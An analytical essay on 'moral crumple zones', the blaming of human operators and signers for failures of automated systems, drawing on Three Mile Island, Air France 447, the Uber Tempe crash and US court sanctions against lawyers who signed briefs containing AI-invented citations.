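# Moral crumple zones and nominal human sign-off on AI-produced work

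## What a moral crumple zone is, and what a professional signature promises

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from research on aircraft, power stations and self-driving cars, but it also applies to office work. Suppose a lawyer has ten minutes to approve an AI-drafted court brief that would take three hours to check properly. The lawyer reads the opening pages, finds them fluent and sensible, and signs. If the brief cites a case that does not exist, the judge will want an explanation from the lawyer who signed it. Doctors who approve AI-written messages and engineers who stamp AI-drafted reports can end up in the same position.

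The ten minutes and the three hours are only an illustration, but the gap is real. An AI system can produce a literature review or a data analysis within moments, as *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out, but anyone deciding whether to rely on it may have to read the original sources, reproduce a result or consult another expert. These checks take just as long when the draft is sound. The longest legal brief collected for *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of software that looks for false citations, had 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. A reader would have about eleven seconds per citation in three hours, and 0.6 seconds in ten minutes.

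Some errors are much easier to find than others. A quick search of a legal database exposes a hallucination (plausible but false AI output), such as an invented case. When a draft cites a real case that does not support its claim, somebody has to read the case to find the error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that tools which only confirm that a case exists miss this kind of error. When a draft leaves out a relevant authority, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. A signer can therefore do some honest checking and still give only nominal sign-off, which is approval without a check that could find the errors that matter.

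### Elish's term

The anthropologist M. C. Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), took the image from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because blame falls on the nearest human operator.

Elish developed the idea from accidents at a nuclear plant, on an airliner and in a self-driving test car, and insisted that it means more than scapegoating. Somebody has to pick a scapegoat, but a moral crumple zone can result from how an organisation divides up the work, whether or not anyone intends it. If a law firm's policy is that the AI system only drafts and a lawyer always reviews, every error in a filed brief counts by definition as a failure of review rather than of the software, however little time the firm allowed for reviewing.

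Elish's concept is limited to perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and she expressly set legal liability aside. Her more modest claim about the law is that public perceptions may influence formal accountability through news coverage and accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights. A signer can therefore lose their reputation without owing damages, or owe damages under a rule that most people think is fair.

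The other limit is that the term already implies the blame is misplaced, because Elish's definition refers to responsibility *misattributed* to someone with limited control. Anyone who applies it to a signer must first show that the signer's control was limited. A lawyer who has the time and the database access to check a brief but signs it without looking is careless. Signers also differ from most of the operators in Elish's cases, who had to react to a machine in motion, because a brief doesn't change while the signer reviews it and the signer can decline to sign.

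### What a signature promises

A professional signature has traditionally been a promise that the signer is competent to judge the work, has checked it, and will accept the consequences if it is wrong. Guidance from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) treats an engineer's stamp as a mark of "responsible charge" over the contents. Signing someone else's work is a familiar problem even without AI. *Sealing and Signing of Work Prepared by Others*, a guideline from the New York State Education Department (NYSED), deals with design professionals who put their seal on such work and cites a state rule on unprofessional conduct.

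The U.S. Supreme Court gave an unusually blunt account of the promise to check in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore, a lawyer, had signed papers alleging that the other side forged his client's signature. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis and had not been investigated enough, and imposed a $100,000 sanction on LeFlore's law firm, later shifting half of it to LeFlore himself. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as it then stood, a signature certified that the signer had read the paper and believed, after reasonable inquiry, that it had a basis in fact and law. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the judge could punish the signer but not the firm. He reasoned that a signing lawyer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing, the lawyer also represents that "he personally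 has applied his own judgment".

Justice Marshall dissented. He thought the individual and the firm could both be held responsible, and that a firm with money at stake might supervise its lawyers better. A 1993 amendment to Rule 11 brought the law closer to his view on firms but kept the signer's personal duty.

Three legal terms describe what accepting the consequences can mean. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by taking less care than a reasonable person, or a competent professional, would take. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A non-delegable duty stays with the person who owes it even when someone or something else does the work. A lawyer with a non-delegable duty cannot use the excuse that software wrote the brief, but can sometimes still argue that a careful lawyer would have missed the error too, since Rule 11 required *reasonable*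 inquiry. Under strict liability, the lawyer could use neither excuse.

AI drafting can weaken some of the three promises while leaving others intact. A lawyer who wrote a brief from scratch had to read the cases, so much of the checking happened during the writing. A partner who signed a junior colleague's brief relied on another trained person who had read them and could answer questions about them. With an AI draft, possibly nobody has read the cases. In that case, the signer may be as competent as ever and will still face the judge, but the promise that the work was checked is empty. The promise of competence can weaken as well. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes peer reviewers who remain formally responsible for judgments that they cannot explain or defend. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, notes that organisations adopt AI to take work off their most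 skilled people, and then need those same people's skills to validate its output.

Journalists already disagree about this. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. One, at a German public broadcaster, recalled a woman who had to leave her post over an AI-generated image in a news report. The interviewee pitied her because she had been busy and stressed, but still thought the outcome was right, saying "we own our stories". A journalist at a Chinese state-affiliated outlet described the limits on checking: "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far."

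A manager in the same study held management responsible, because no broadcaster could hire 15,000 people to double-check AI texts. The manager made an exception for staff who used AI negligently or skipped the approval procedure. Yu and colleagues think this exception matters a great deal. When approved tools and procedures do not fit the job, people work around them, and responsibility returns to individuals where compliance is hardest. The study is based on 16 interviews, so it cannot show how often this happens.

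### Why checking a machine is hard

Psychologists knew about the difficulty long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again by the time something breaks. Worst of all, operators have what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they must judge whether the machine is doing the job well when the company installed it for doing the job better than they did.

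A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write readings in a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can sign off by ticking a box marked "I have reviewed this draft" without noticing what the draft says.

Only some of this applies to paperwork. The half-hour limit applies less well because it comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, and reading a brief is a more active task. The loss of skill applies better, and so does the effect of a good track record. After fifty clean drafts, few people read the next one as closely as the first. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes the problem worse, and experiments with doctors have measured how many errors they miss.

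In principle, a signer could safely check less after testing the tool on similar work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) considers a lawyer who has often used an AI tool to summarise short documents and now wants it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. She can infer little from that experience about the new task, and the model may have changed under the same name. Without a proper test, she must either verify everything or accept significant risk. Software can do some of the checking, and people also miss errors. The AI agent in *Who Checks the Citations?* found more than ten citation typos that human authors had missed in briefs that predate language models.

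### What the person is there for

If people check machines this poorly, it is worth asking why laws keep requiring them to. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. They list nine possible purposes:

- correcting the system's errors and biases, or adjusting its output to an unusual case
- taking over, or shutting things down, when the system fails
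- giving reasons for a decision
- respecting the dignity of the people whom the decision affects
- being available for liability or censure
- standing in as proof that somebody has done something about the risk
- slowing the process down
- keeping a human being in a job
- connecting the system to its users

Someone who spends ten minutes on a document that takes three hours to review will correct few of its errors, but their signature still supplies someone to blame, shows that something has been done and keeps a person employed. An organisation can therefore comply with a rule requiring human review and get very little of the error correction that the public probably expects. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, though they don't estimate how many.

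Real human review is worth having, even when it is poor. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer was involved, 44% were wrong.

Crootof and colleagues borrow an earlier term from Elish and Tim Hwang, "liability sponge" (some writers say liability sink), for a person who bears legal responsibility because the law cannot reach anyone else as easily. A moral crumple zone also absorbs blame, but it does so for the benefit of the people who designed, bought and deployed a machine that appears faultless. *Humans in the Loop* does not treat all such blame as unfair. A doctor who uses advisory software and keeps the final decision may legitimately answer for it, if the doctor has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it.

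### Three questions for any signer

That condition suggests what to ask when signed work goes wrong.

1. Could the signer have found the error?
2. Did the signer have the time and authority to act?
3. Who bore the cost?

A signer's capacity to check consists of the knowledge and information to find an error and the time and authority to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly requires that an overseer understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Otherwise, the overseer has responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

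When signed-off work causes harm, the signer may be fined or lose a licence, job or reputation. The client or patient also suffers a loss, which discussions of fairness to professionals can easily leave out. Penalising a signer who could have checked the work but didn't is ordinary accountability, while the term "moral crumple zone" fits when the signer is penalised despite lacking the capacity to check. Excusing the signer still leaves the injured person to bear the loss unless someone else compensates them. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, argues that negligence and product liability rules, along with contract terms that limit liability, insulate AI makers from responsibility for the harm their products cause, and it proposes shifting liability towards them.

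A serious reply to all this is that the lawyer with ten minutes should not have signed. A signature is worth something to a court or a patient only because the signer can withhold it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's view, putting the whole sanction on the signer would also give that person the strongest reason to take care. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues on economic grounds that lawyers check AI-drafted briefs because courts have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it.

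The reply is persuasive for a professional who controls the workload. A penalty cannot give such a person more time, but it can make them take on fewer briefs. The reply is less persuasive where an employer sets the quota and can replace anyone who refuses. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes an old bargain in public administration, in which officials accept tight limits on their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. A signer on a quota has similar limits but no such protection from blame. Even so, a signer who certifies having read a document without reading it has made a false statement, even if the workload was heavy. The signer deserves some blame for that, and so may whoever set the ten-minute limit.

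## Three accidents in which operators took the blame

Accident investigators have long had to divide responsibility between the person who made the last mistake and the people who arranged the work. In the accidents behind the idea of a moral crumple zone, the operators made mistakes, some of them serious, so these cases test whether the idea is more than an excuse for operators.

### Three Mile Island

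The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had two circuits of water. One carried heat away from the reactor core, and the other took up that heat and turned into steam to drive a turbine. At 4 am on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow in the second circuit. At first the automatic systems worked. The reactor shut down, backup pumps started, and a relief valve opened to release pressure from the core. But the relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Some of the backup water could not get through because a worker had left another valve closed after a routine test two days earlier.

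No instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water was left. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system had too much water, when it had too little, and switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without proper cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

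Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish also found an Associated Press story that began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. The plant's owner showed visitors a film that blamed "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". Time's *Human error is to blame* called this explanation glib and suggested the film would need editing after a report by the regulator's staff. The film's account was self-serving but closer than the headlines to what historians now believe.

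A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended designing control rooms around the people who use them. But it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

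That is probably true, but something similar is true of almost anyone who acts last in a chain of failures. The accident would also have been minor if the relief valve had closed, or if a gauge had shown the water level. Managers knew the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks and chose not to shut down the reactor to fix it. They had also told workers to use shortcuts when testing valves to save time and money.

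Three Mile Island is a clear example of a moral crumple zone because, as Elish points out, the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked sufficient information or authority to correct it. A lawyer who judges an AI-drafted brief by how well it reads makes a mistake similar to theirs. Good legal prose used to be some evidence that the writer had read the cases, but it is an indirect gauge, like the tank that stayed full.

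### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the flight computer switched from a mode called Normal Law to Alternate Law. Under Normal Law, the computer overrides any command that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Alternate Law lacks this protection, so the pilots lost it just as they had to start flying by hand.

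One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose. A synthetic voice announced a stall. Every pilot learns to push the nose down in a stall, but he kept pulling back. The other pilot tried to take over and pushed his own stick forward. Neither knew they were working against each other, because the two control sticks of an Airbus give no physical feedback about each other.

The stall warning then became misleading. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it made the reading valid again and restarted the warning. Raising the nose, which was wrong, silenced it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

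French investigators listed several causes, including the cockpit's feedback to the crew, poor training and the crew's responses, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN quoted the investigators' phrase "total loss of cognitive control" and mentioned only later in the story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, although this aircraft still had the old ones.

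Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots made this outcome likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when something goes wrong. If the handover then fails, the certified machine has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot can have failed. The guidance Elish cites is American and covers small aircraft, so it is weak evidence of how regulators approved the A330. Similar reasoning appears when a software company warns that its AI system makes mistakes and tells users to check everything. An invented court case then no longer counts as a malfunction of the product, and any failure is the user's.

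French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally liable for the crash of Air France 447. Investigating judges dismissed the case against both companies in 2019, and a lower court acquitted them in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), an appeals court, convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. It also held that Air France had negligently failed to train crews to deal with iced-up Pitot tubes, and that this had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths.

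The fines equal a few minutes of either company's revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The companies' reputations mattered more to the families. Daniele Lamy, who lost a son in the crash and leads the victims' association, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus pointed out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the earlier decisions.

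The 2023 acquittal suggests one reason blame so often stops at the operator. Prosecutors had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash, and they failed to prove the second. A crash is much easier to connect to a pilot's control inputs than to a training programme designed years earlier. A moral crumple zone can therefore form even when every court and investigator acts in good faith.

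Air France 447 is still a less clear example than Three Mile Island. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, while the appeals court faulted their training. These views are compatible, because a pilot can know how to recover from a stall and still fail to recognise one when the instruments give conflicting readings.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

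On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

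| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification returned to "other", and the car planned to steer around her |
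| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| about 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded and the car began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez started to steer, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber did train its operators to expect this, and the operators told investigators that they saw it routinely.

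Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a hazard called for hard braking, the car waited while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If a crash was still coming after that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether, not if it would just make the crash less severe.

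The car was a modified Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during self-driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre recreated the crash on a test track and found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

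The evidence against Vasquez is strong too. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, but records show her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

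The NTSB found that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against inattention, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but readers can easily mistake "probable cause" for a finding of it.

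Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. About a week after the crash, before investigators had published any findings, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

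### Why the maker took the blame for Therac-25

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed a particular series of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting it had not. The technician would then try again. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake".

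Elish offers two main explanations. The first is that the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. At Three Mile Island and in Tempe, people were assigning blame within days. The second is that the Therac-25 technicians could not have known anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain.

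The second explanation seems stronger. Time may have helped in the Air France 447 case, where the companies' convictions came 17 years after the crash. It did not help Vasquez, whom the grand jury indicted after the NTSB had published a detailed account of Uber's failures. The difference was that she could have seen Herzberg by looking up, whereas the Therac-25 technicians' screens did not show the overdoses.

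If that is right, signers should expect to be blamed for most errors in AI drafts, because the errors are visible on the page. An invented court case looks like something the lawyer could have caught, even if the firm allowed ten minutes for three hours' work. The Therac-25 would be a better comparison for software that showed a doctor the correct prescription to approve and then sent a different one to the pharmacy.

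### Can an operator be at fault and still be a crumple zone?

The best argument for blaming Vasquez is that her job was to watch the road and she was watching something else. She had trained for three weeks and had driven the route in self-driving mode 73 times. Uber banned phone use, and over 11 months it fired nine operators and retrained another nine for breaking that rule. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue. She had the knowledge, time and authority to act, and she could take control by touching the brake. Calling her a moral crumple zone could suggest that nothing she did would have mattered, when looking up would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

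The best argument against blaming Vasquez is that a different operator might well have done the same thing, and that Uber could have reduced the risk. The NTSB described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the drop in attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber's cars used to carry two operators, but in autumn 2017 the company removed the second one so that it could run more cars. It had a camera pointing at the driver's seat but seldom reviewed the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. She had received an award for her performance a few months before the crash. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, calls it very surprising that the NTSB accepted so much of this and still blamed Vasquez in its statement of probable cause.

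Uber's later changes support this argument, because none of them depended on finding a more conscientious operator than Vasquez. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time. It also removed the one-second delay and changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

Both arguments can be right, because Uber's carelessness does not excuse Vasquez, and a court could have found both at fault. Elish says plainly that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and never claims that operators are innocent. The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore still applies when an operator deserves some of the blame, but it becomes the narrower claim that operators are blamed for other people's failures as well as their own.

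The Three Mile Island operators are a good example under the stricter test, which asks whether the person lacked the capacity to prevent the harm, but Vasquez is a poor one. The main problem in her case was that nobody else faced criminal punishment. A lighter sentence for her would not have fixed that, but a successful case against Uber might have.

Operators can also receive too little blame. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that the Paris appeals court called Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Taken literally, that would leave no responsibility for a pilot who kept pulling back on the stick during a stall.

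### When the operator is a professional who signs

A professional who approves AI-drafted work usually has a weaker excuse than any of these operators, because the professional can decline to sign. Declining can still cause harm if a deadline passes or a patient needs treatment, but the professional normally has time to ask for help or explain the problem.

A professional licence is evidence of general competence, but it does not show that a radiologist knows which tumours a particular AI system tends to miss, or that the hospital has told them. Doctors and lawyers train for years, whereas Vasquez needed only an ordinary driver's licence, and clients pay them for judgement that the clients cannot easily check. That is a reason to expect more of them, but the Air France pilots were licensed professionals too, and the appeals court still found that their airline had not prepared them for the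 failure they faced.

The choice to sign also matters less if the employer later changes the job. Vasquez started her training when Uber still put two people in each car, and a few months later she was working alone. A doctor might agree to review 20 AI drafts a day and then have the quota raised to 60. Staying is a kind of consent to the new terms, though a weak one for somebody who needs the salary. The doctor can still refuse to sign each draft, but that choice means little if the hospital punishes refusals.

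## Lawyers who signed AI-drafted court filings

American judges treat signing a filing as a real choice. When two lawyers in a Kansas patent case admitted that they had never read the briefs carrying their names, the judge answered that "they did not have to sign the documents". Since 2023, judges have written many orders about false AI-generated citations. The more careful orders set out who drafted a filing, who read it and who only signed it, so readers can assess what each signer could have caught.

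### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs most papers that lawyers present to federal courts in civil cases. By signing, filing or later relying on a paper, a lawyer certifies a belief that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. An invented case fails this test because it is not law. The lawyer must also have formed that belief through an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances".

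Judges apply an objective test, asking what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so honest belief in a false citation is no defence. Courts disagree about which standard applies when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the problem. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires a finding of bad faith if the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the filing, while in Kansas carelessness is enough.

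Courts still follow *Pavelic & LeFlore* and call the duty to check a filing non-delegable, because lawyers who sign are vouching for their own judgement. They may hand the research to a junior colleague or to ChatGPT, but they remain responsible for checking it. Some judges go further and specify what the signer must do personally. A California appeals court wrote in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

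Rule 11 limits any penalty to what will deter the lawyer, and others in the same position, from repeating the conduct. Judges can use it to penalise lawyers, law firms and the parties to a case, but not the company that made the software, however the software performed.

### Five names on two briefs

Lexos Media, a patent company, sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a website's cursor. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had applied only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Lexos's lawyers had to argue that the mistake was too minor to justify exclusion.

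Sandeep Seth, who had practised law for over 30 years, wrote most of a response filed in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). He asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's request, with supporting case law. Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas listed eleven problems with the response. One cited case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson herself had handled. Other passages attributed invented quotations to real cases or misdescribed what the cases had decided. Some of the errors also appeared in a second brief.

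Five lawyers had their names on both briefs.

| Lawyer | Role | Before filing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Co-counsel and main author | Used ChatGPT and did not check its citations | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the case, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer and head of his firm | Looked at neither brief | $3,000 fine and an order to introduce checking procedures |
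| Kenneth Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Read neither brief and was abroad on holiday when they were filed | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper | Local lawyer in Kansas | Read both briefs on the day they were due but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell | Junior lawyer at Joe's firm | Drafted other parts of one brief and made small edits to Seth's work | No fine |

Robinson also publicly admonished all five. Her fines reflected more than whether each lawyer had read the filing. She gave a lot of weight to Cooper's remorse and his firm's new policies, and she criticised Joe and Kula for accepting no responsibility.

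Seth had the most sympathetic excuse. His mother and aunt were dying when he wrote the brief, and he said he had meant to check the citations but either forgot or believed he already had. Robinson replied that he could have asked the court for more time or his colleagues for help. She was less patient with his claim that he had written about 95% of the brief himself, because ChatGPT had supplied every citation except generic references to the standard for expert evidence. Seth later called the episode "an embarrassing lesson" in a statement to Law360 for *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

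Joe and Kula argued that they had no reason to suspect AI use because their firm banned it. But the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Joe did not tell the court how the firm enforced it. Such a ban may even be harmful if it leads people to think they no longer need to look for the errors it is meant to prevent.

Cooper did more than either of them. The court did not let lawyers from outside the district file papers directly, so Lexos needed a local lawyer to sign and submit them. Cooper read both briefs in full and noticed nothing odd in the citations, which is unsurprising because invented cases tend to look like real ones. But he had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, so he knew how to look one up.

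Doell comes closest to being a moral crumple zone. He was the most junior lawyer on the case, and nobody had asked him to question the legal research of a colleague with three decades of experience. Robinson said his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". She still found that he had broken Rule 11, since a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors. But she directed the remedy at Joe, whose new procedures would also cover Doell's work. This seems a sensible way to treat a signer with little authority, but a public finding of misconduct may still hurt a junior lawyer's career more than a $3,000 fine hurts the head of a firm.

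The errors also hurt Lexos, because Robinson let the company refile its main brief only with the false material deleted, which left three of its original case citations. Seth said Lexos had not known he was using AI. Overstock's lawyers had compiled a table of the errors, but Robinson could not award their fees under Rule 11 because she had started the sanctions process herself.

### Signers who relied on someone else

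Maren Bam owned a law firm that represented people claiming disability benefits. Its review process appeared thorough. A contract lawyer wrote each brief, a staff lawyer spot-checked the citations, and Bam reviewed the final version before signing. The firm had even warned the contract lawyer that courts were "cracking down on the use of artificial intelligence".

In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Arizona found that only five to seven of the 19 citations in a brief signed by a lawyer named Bam were real and broadly accurate. Three cited nonexistent cases, which the brief attributed to three judges of the same court. Bam accepted responsibility but stressed that she had relied on two other lawyers. The judge described this defence as "I did not know AI was likely used, much less misused", and rejected it because Bam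 had a duty to find out before she signed.

The judge removed Bam from the case, struck out the brief and ordered her to write to the three judges. Bam also had to send the order to every judge hearing her other cases. The court later vacated part of the order on other grounds. Her client, Argelia Mavy, had to find a new lawyer or continue without one.

Bam was not a moral crumple zone in any useful sense, because she had designed the process, chosen the writer and pressed the staff lawyer to finish a late brief. The contract lawyer and the staff lawyer had less control over the work, and the order did not name them, because Rule 11 applied to the lawyer who signed.

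Courts can also penalize a boss who did not sign. Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer at Lenden Webb's California firm, signed a letter to the court that cited one invented case and misdescribed another. Webb's name appeared in the signature block, but he had not read the letter. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang sanctioned Cervantes first. In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he then fined Webb $1,001 and ordered him to take classes on supervision and AI. Rule 11 does not cover disputes over the exchange of evidence, so Kang relied on local court rules and the court's general power to discipline lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) described the case as apparently rare because the fine was mainly for poor supervision.

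Webb told Kang that a salesman for the firm's AI research tool had said there was "no way" it could hallucinate, but he also admitted having read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy. The assurance is a reason to blame the vendor too, but it doesn't explain why Webb failed to read a letter with his name on it. Lawyers have had good reason to distrust such assurances. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real sources before answering. Newer tools may do better.

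Large firms with more resources have had the same problem. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, apologised for AI errors in a filing. Its AI policy and a second review had both failed to prevent the errors.

A second reviewer adds little if each reviewer trusts the other. Lawyers also have a social reason not to check each other's work. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction*, a law firm's commentary on *Mavy*, suggests asking outside lawyers to confirm that each case in a draft is real, but acknowledges that the request is "borderline offensive" and could damage the relationship. Checking their citations privately avoids the insult, but someone has to pay for the time.

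Local lawyers who vouch for out-of-state lawyers are especially exposed. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Jeffrey Goldin swore to remain responsible for the filings of Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer. The two then submitted at least eight invented citations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), the judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

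Penalties also depend on how lawyers behave once a judge asks questions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent case of this kind, the lawyers stood by cases that ChatGPT had invented and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disciplined two lawyers who had repeatedly denied that AI might have caused their errors. Much of the punishment in such cases is for misleading the court, so its severity is a poor measure of how much blame a careless signature deserves.

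### Why the courts are so strict

The courts' best argument is that these errors are quick to find. A lawyer can type a citation into a legal database and learn within a minute or two whether the case exists. Searching the case for a quotation takes little longer. The eleven problems in *Lexos* involved eleven different cases, so at five minutes each, someone who knew no patent law could have looked them all up in under an hour.

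Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the lawyers in *Lexos* had the information they needed, or could have had it by opening the file. They could have asked for an extension or refused to sign. All of them were able to check for errors of this kind, though it is unclear whether Doell had the authority to challenge Seth. Time pressure is a weak excuse when the check is so short. In another case, a partner apologised for invented quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Drafting with AI should have left him more time for checking.

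Holding each lawyer strictly responsible also stops lawyers from using one another as an excuse. Five lawyers put their names on the Lexos briefs, and nobody checked the citations. If trusting a colleague were a defence, four of the five could have used it, and each extra signature would have given the others another reason not to check.

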